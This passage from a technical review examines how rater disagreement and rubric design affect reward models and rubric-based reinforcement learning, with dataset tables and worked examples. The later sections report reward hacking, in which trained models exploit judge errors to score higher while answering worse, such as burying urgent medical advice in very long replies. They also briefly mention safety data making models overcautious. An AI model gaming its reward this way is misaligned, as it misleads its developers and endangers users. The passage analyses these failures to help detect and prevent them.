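These results transfer only partly to reward models. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, so it can represent a split directly. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score. Soft labels can correct its average confidence, but a near-zero difference between two scores can still mean either that raters are generally indifferent or that they have strong, opposed preferences. This may be why training on every label did not help Zhang's standard models find pairs that divided raters. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Beyond the Binary* that reward models trained on binary choices fail to capture the preferences of a diverse group of users.

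### HelpSteer2's gain on RewardBench

Some people take HelpSteer2 as evidence that higher agreement produces much better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one Llama 3 70B reward model on HelpSteer2 and another on the original HelpSteer, then tested both on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks. Each task has a prompt and two answers, and a model passes if it gives the better answer a higher reward.

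| RewardBench category | Trained on HelpSteer | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 59.7 | 80.3 |
| Safety | 56.8 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning | 54.9 | 90.7 |
| **Overall** | 66.1 | 88.8 |

The overall gain is 22.7 points, but the datasets differ in much more than how consistently people graded the answers.

| Feature | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | business tasks with documents, 2,492 characters on average | mostly from ChatGPT users, 713 characters on average |
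| Longer conversations | none | about 29% of samples |
| Source of answers | one 43-billion-parameter model | models of several sizes and generations, and some people |
| Average answer | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 2, which graders scored one after the other |
| Graders per answer | 1 | at least 3 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correlation of verbosity with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |

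Several of these changes could improve a reward model even if agreement stayed the same. More varied answers give the model more differences to learn from, and a weaker link between verbosity and helpfulness makes it less likely to reward length. The model trained on the original HelpSteer also did slightly better on ordinary chat. That would be surprising if noisy labels were the dataset's main problem, although the chat tasks may be too easy to show the effect of noise.

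The safety score of 92.8 measures whether a model prefers a refusal to an answer that complies with an unsafe request. Wang and colleagues excluded unsafe content from HelpSteer2, so the score shows that helpfulness ratings on ordinary prompts can transfer to choices about refusals. It does not show what happens when a developer trains on ratings from graders who disagree about harm.

### Controlled tests of filtering and format

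*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closer to isolating the effect of adjudication. Wang and colleagues trained three reward models on the same comparisons and changed only which labels they kept.

| Training labels | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest three, without high-disagreement items | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| Closest three, with high-disagreement items | 92.7 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
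| All labels, with high-disagreement items | 92.3 | 82.2 | 93.2 |

Filtering improved the overall score by 1.4 points, far less than the gap between the two HelpSteer datasets. Restoring the disputed items, about 10% of the total, hardly affected safety. Wang and colleagues conclude that the smaller, cleaner dataset trains better models.

The differences are small enough that other choices matter. Removing 42 prompts that resembled RewardBench prompts lowered the top score from 93.7 to 93.3, a drop equal to the gap between the last two rows. The researchers also selected each model's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable. All three models started from a regression model that had been trained on filtered HelpSteer2 ratings and scored 93.0 by itself, so the test cannot show what would happen if a project never filtered its data.

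RewardBench also favours filtering because each task has only one answer that counts as correct, so a model gets no credit for recognising that people disagree. Wang and colleagues stopped using the benchmark in the HelpSteer3-Preference study because the best models scored above 95% and some tasks contained artifacts, such as correct maths answers formatted differently from incorrect ones.

The same 2024 study compared reward models trained on ratings with models trained on choices. The graders had scored both answers before choosing between them, so both kinds of model could be trained on the same prompts and answers. The best regression model, which used the ratings, scored 93.0. Among the Bradley–Terry models trained from scratch on the choices, the best scored 92.7 and the plain version scored 91.5. The best one multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly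 better" to 3 for "much better", so that clear preferences had more influence.

Asking graders to choose between two answers can also reveal differences that a short rating scale hides. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, graders consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training on the ratings and then on the choices produced the 93.7 in the table. Deriving the choices from the ratings, instead of collecting them from graders, gave 92.9.

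### Preference strength and reliability after filtering

If strong preferences are more reliable, giving them extra weight should reduce the effect of accidental grading errors. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether they are more reliable using HelpSteer3, where graders compare answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They held out one grader's vote, kept only cases where the other graders all favoured the same answer, and checked whether the held-out grader agreed.

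| Average strength of the other votes | Held-out votes | Held-out grader agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger preferences do predict the held-out vote here, but filtering guarantees the two 100% figures. HelpSteer3 went through the same filter as HelpSteer2-Preference, so the three votes it keeps on a comparison never differ by more than 2 points. If two graders vote 2, any vote for the other answer is −1 or lower, at least 3 points away, so the filter removes the comparison. A dissenting vote can remain in the dataset only if it is −1 and the other two votes are 1.

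The counts fit this explanation exactly. With three votes each, the test's 2,467 comparisons would supply 7,401 held-out votes. A comparison with a dissenter supplies only the dissenter's vote, because holding out either of the other votes leaves two that disagree. The table implies 118 dissenting votes, which leaves 7,401 − 2 × 118 = 7,165 votes, the number in the test. In the unfiltered data that Zhang and colleagues examined, graders strongly preferred opposite answers on 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of MultiPref pairs.

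Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show how much such filtering changes the apparent reliability of HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The third column below gives the reliability of a three-grader mean, estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Method of estimating reliability | One grader | Mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| All graders | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| One grader against the others | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| The three graders kept for each answer | 0.78 | 0.91 |

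When developers test a reward model against human scores, even a model that predicted the true quality of every answer could correlate with the scores only up to the square root of their reliability. The limit is about 0.85 for a reliability of 0.73 and 0.95 for 0.91. If developers filter the test scores in a way that raises their reliability, a reward model can therefore appear to improve even though its predictions stay the same.

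Khorasani and colleagues also tried adjusting for uncertainty while training the final model. They divided the reward gap by a scale q set for each prompt, so a gap of 0.81 implies a 69% preference when q is 1 and 60% when q is 2. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with this scale and an adjustment for answer length, beat an ordinary DPO model on 65.3% of 800 prompts. A version with the same scale for every prompt won on 56.6%.

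This suggests that treating prompts differently can improve training, but q may not measure disagreement between people. The researchers estimated q from the errors of auxiliary models, without using individual graders' votes, and they caution that it may reflect other problems with those models. They used another reward model to pick the winning answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether people who disagree with the majority would prefer the new answers.

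## How rubric design affects rewards computed from rubrics

Some developers now train models with rewards computed from rubrics instead of a reward model learned from human ratings. Each prompt has a rubric of weighted criteria. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned, which is essentially how HealthBench scores answers. Most of the studies below train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

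In this arrangement, people no longer score the answers, but they still write or revise criteria, choose weights and check samples of the judge's verdicts. They can disagree at each step. A badly worded criterion affects every answer the judge checks against it, not just one score as a grader's mistake would.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI adopted an early version of this method partly because of problems with human safety labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) explains that annotators with vague instructions may rely on personal biases. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such problems often requires collecting new labels.

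Mu and colleagues instead divided their safety policy into yes/no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology." An AI judge estimated the probability that each statement was true, and they added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the reward from a model trained on helpfulness. They labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the judge's instructions. The largest judge matched those labels 93.6% of the time.

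The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines refusing unsafe requests with answering safe ones, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, which fits the researchers' concern that human safety data can make a model overcautious. But the precise rules may have contributed as much to the gain as the AI judge did, because detailed guidelines also made people far more consistent in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

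### One disputed criterion

Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed drain cleaner. A judge compares two answers using a rubric with three criteria.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to call emergency services immediately | 5 | disputed | met |
| Warns against making the child vomit | 3 | met | not met |
| Says to keep the container to show the doctors | 2 | met | met |

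Answer A recommends "urgent medical help", but only in its fourth paragraph. If that meets the first criterion, A scores 10/10 = 1.0 and B scores 7/10 = 0.7. If it doesn't, A scores 0.5, less than B.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. With that division, the higher-scoring answer in a group of two gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between their rewards, so a single disputed verdict can decide which answer training reinforces. In a group of 16, one verdict matters less, but it can still change which answers are above average.

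The weights can also reverse which response scores higher. If the emergency call is worth 3 points and the warning about vomiting is worth 5, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5 even under the strict reading. Two people who agree on every verdict could still train the model in opposite directions if they choose different weights.

Asking the judge several times does not settle what the criterion means. With the original weights, A's average reward is 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the share of verdicts that accept its wording, so A scores higher than B whenever p exceeds 40%. Dropping the criterion would favor A, which would score 5/5 to B's 2/5, because the rubric would no longer give B credit for its clear instruction to call for help.

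### Dropping criteria that the judge applies inconsistently

*RAR²* (2026), from Tencent and several universities, describes how to decide which criteria to drop. The judge checks each answer against each criterion five times. A criterion is useful if the verdicts differ between answers but stay the same when the judge rechecks an answer. If repeated verdicts on one answer vary almost as much as verdicts on different answers, most of the apparent difference between answers is noise.

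The method measures this with the Spearman–Brown formula, using repeated verdicts from one judge in place of several graders. The training program keeps a criterion if there is at least a 55% probability that its mean verdict has a reliability of one half or more. With five verdicts, a reliability of one half requires a correlation of only 1/6 between two verdicts on the same answer. The program also keeps criteria with too little evidence against them, and any worth at least 8 points. The 8-point rule protects the most important criteria on HealthBench's ten-point scale, but it would not have protected the five-point emergency-call criterion in the example.

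This is intra-rater reliability, not validity, so a judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time would pass. Having the judge always choose its most likely output made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

To check the filtered rewards, two experts independently labelled each item (one criterion applied to one answer), and a third settled disagreements. The experts could choose "pass" or "fail" when testing ordinary rubric rewards, and for RAR² they could also choose "drop" if the criterion should not count for that answer. On PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, four AI judges matched the final expert labels on 72% to 83% of items without the filter and 96% to 98% with it. These figures do not measure how often the first two experts agreed.

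The filter also cannot explain an improvement this large. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, ordinary rewards had the wrong verdict on 27.8% of items. RAR² dropped 15.1% of items. Even if all of those had been errors, more than a tenth of the items should still have had the wrong verdict, but only 1.8% did. Either the verdicts or the expert labels must have differed between the two tests. In the first test, the share of items that experts passed also varied from 36.0% to 38.0% across the four judges, although all four graded the same items. The experts may have labelled the items separately for each judge, and if they could see that judge's decisions, they would have agreed with it more often.

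The training results are more convincing. The table gives HealthBench scores for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 46.2 |
| RAR², 40% threshold | 46.7 |
| RAR², 55% threshold | 49.7 |
| RAR², 70% threshold | 44.6 |
| Random removal, at the same rate as with the 55% threshold | 43.1 |

Removing criteria helped only when the program chose them well. The 70% threshold removed 25.8% of the criteria on HealthBench and did worse than no filter, so the method needs careful tuning. With the 55% threshold, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 69.7 to 74.3.

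The same AI judge provided the training rewards and the test scores, but *RAR²* also reports a blind comparison by experts. The experts preferred the answer from the model trained with the filter in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the other answer in 9. On PRBench the counts were 79 and 18. This is good evidence that the answers improved, because the experts judged overall quality rather than applying the rubric.

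### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

A criterion can be perfectly reliable and still say little about which answer is better. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the fixed points with a model from educational testing. It treats criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong answers from weak ones:

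P(answer meets criterion) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here z is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. When a is high, the chance of meeting the criterion rises steeply with quality. Unlike the Rasch model discussed earlier, this version has no term for each grader's strictness, because one AI judge gives all the verdicts.

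The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, given a starting assumption that most answers are near average. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and it learns from new verdicts during training.

Suppose two criteria carry equal points and have a discrimination of 1, but one has a difficulty of 0 and the other a difficulty of 2. Under a points system, an answer that meets only the easy criterion gets the same reward as one that meets only the hard criterion. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the item response model gives the first answer a reward of 0.43 and the second a reward of 0.62.

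This reduces the influence of disagreements over points, but a criterion can be important without revealing much about general quality. If answers that tell the parent to call an ambulance are no better in other respects than answers that don't, the emergency criterion will have low discrimination and receive little weight, even if every physician would give it the most points. The model also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a safety rubric that rewards both caution and helpfulness. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need more than one quality score.

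The method raised Qwen3.5-4B's average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the method improves answers is fairly weak.

The researchers also flipped some of the judge's verdicts and measured how closely the resulting training signal matched the original. The table compares their method with a simple count of criteria met, at the same error level. In these tests, they estimated each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from 48 answers per prompt, without the network.

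| Simulated errors | Advantage of the item response reward |
|---|---|
| Random errors on 30% of the criteria | +5.1 points |
| Errors on criteria with hedged wording | +1.4 |
| Leniency on all criteria | +0.7 |
| Random errors on all criteria | −0.8 |
| Leniency towards longer answers | −1.2 |

The method works best when the errors affect particular criteria, because it can learn that verdicts on those criteria carry little information about quality. A judge that favours long answers makes the same kind of mistake on many criteria, and the model may treat length as a sign of quality. These errors are simulated for an AI judge and are not disagreements between people. However, an ambiguous criterion that people interpret differently could produce errors on that criterion, and a bias that all graders share could produce errors across many criteria.

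A judge's consistency with itself is also weak evidence that another judge would agree with it. GPT-5.5, the judge in this study, agreed with its own earlier verdicts with a kappa of 0.86 to 0.88. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared two AI judges on criteria for research reports, kappa was 0.53. It was lowest, at 0.48, for the criteria with the least weight. The two studies used different tasks, so only part of this gap may come from using a second judge.

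### Human revision of agent safety rubrics

Agents act through tools, such as programs that delete files or send payments, so grading only their final replies would miss many dangerous actions. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents on four dimensions: which tools they use, what information they pass to the tools, what they tell the user and how helpful they are. The weights depend on the task. For a harmful request, tool use counts for 3 points and helpfulness for none, while for a benign request helpfulness counts for 3 and each safety dimension for 0.5.

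Code checks almost every criterion, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. An AI judge decides only whether the agent refused. This removes nearly all disagreement about verdicts, but GPT-5.1 writes the criteria and may write bad criteria.

To test this, the researchers had people revise GPT-5.1's criteria for 200 tasks where the criteria were ambiguous, illogical or too permissive. The revised rubrics were generally stricter. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average scores per task under the original and revised rubrics differed by 0.115. The difference was 0.067 for harmful tasks and 0.186 for "sensitive" ones, where the request is legitimate but a mistake could do harm. Human judgment seems to have mattered most on tasks where an agent must balance safety and helpfulness.

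Loye and colleagues take the small overall difference as support for using GPT-5.1's rubrics. Rubrics from Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model differed from the human version by 0.127 and 0.136. But people made the human version by revising GPT-5.1's draft, which gave GPT-5.1 an advantage in this comparison. Two rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for the same task differed by 0.120, slightly more than its original rubrics differed from the human revisions. The test used only one human version as the reference, so it does not measure how much two people's revisions would differ.

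A more serious limitation of the measure is that the researchers averaged the scores of eight attempts at each task before comparing rubrics, while GRPO learns from differences between those attempts. If a stricter rubric lowered all eight scores by 0.2, the measure would show a difference, but training would stay the same. If it reversed the ranking of the attempts but kept their average score, the measured difference would be zero, but training would favor the attempts that the other rubric scored lowest.

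The trained agents became safer. Qwen3-8B's average risk across four benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% under a simpler reward based on refusals and permitted tools. Its score for ordinary tool use fell from 83.7 to 79.5. The researchers then removed one dimension of the rubric at a time.

| Dimension removed | Safety score | Tool-use score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
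| What the agent tells the user | 72.1 | almost unchanged |
| Which tools it uses | 78.4 | almost unchanged |
| What information it passes to tools | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

In this study, omitting the rubric dimension for replies to the user lowered safety by 12 points. Changing the weights had much less effect. Replacing the fixed weights with ones that an AI model chose for each task changed safety by at most 3 points and tool use by at most 1.

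### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A model can also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes during training. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward without doing better at what the developers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They first compared both judges with about 3,200 expert pass/fail labels in each subject.

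| Judge | Macro-F1 against medical experts | Macro-F1 against science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |

The gap of four to six points had large effects. At regular intervals during training, the researchers had three stronger AI models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

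A fixed sample of answers overstates how accurate a judge will be during training, when any mistake that raises the reward becomes more common. The expert labels covered answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to score well with either judge. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, assuming that an answer had said something it only implied, and accepting a related topic in place of the specific point. A criterion that requires two things is especially risky, since graders and judges may give full credit for only one of them.

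Problems remained even with better verdicts. After medical training with the stronger judge, three AI models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

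Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. But the instructions for the comparison without a rubric said that a short, accurate answer should beat a longer one with several errors. That instruction is reasonable, but it would have favoured the original model, and no humans made the comparison.

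*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria written by physicians. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, not used in the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge applied both sets. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the advice to seek care.

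The researchers argue that simple addition encourages this, because a model can make up for a missed decision with easy extra points. They tested this by editing answers before any training. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their solution groups related criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a group and avoids a specified failure. This raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping also increases the effect of each disputed verdict on the score. If the emergency call and the warning about vomiting formed one group in the drain-cleaner example, the disputed wording would change answer A's score by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

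Other recent papers propose ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model cannot rely on a fixed template. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a check that each part of an answer is necessary and correct, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

High agreement on the existing criteria would not reveal these omissions. Every grader could agree that a long answer mentions dehydration, temperature and medicine, giving a kappa of 1 on those criteria, even if the parent never finds the advice to call a doctor. To check for omissions, developers need people to compare whole answers without the rubric, or to grade them against criteria written separately. If people prefer the answers with lower rewards, training graders further on the same rubric won't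 fix the problem.
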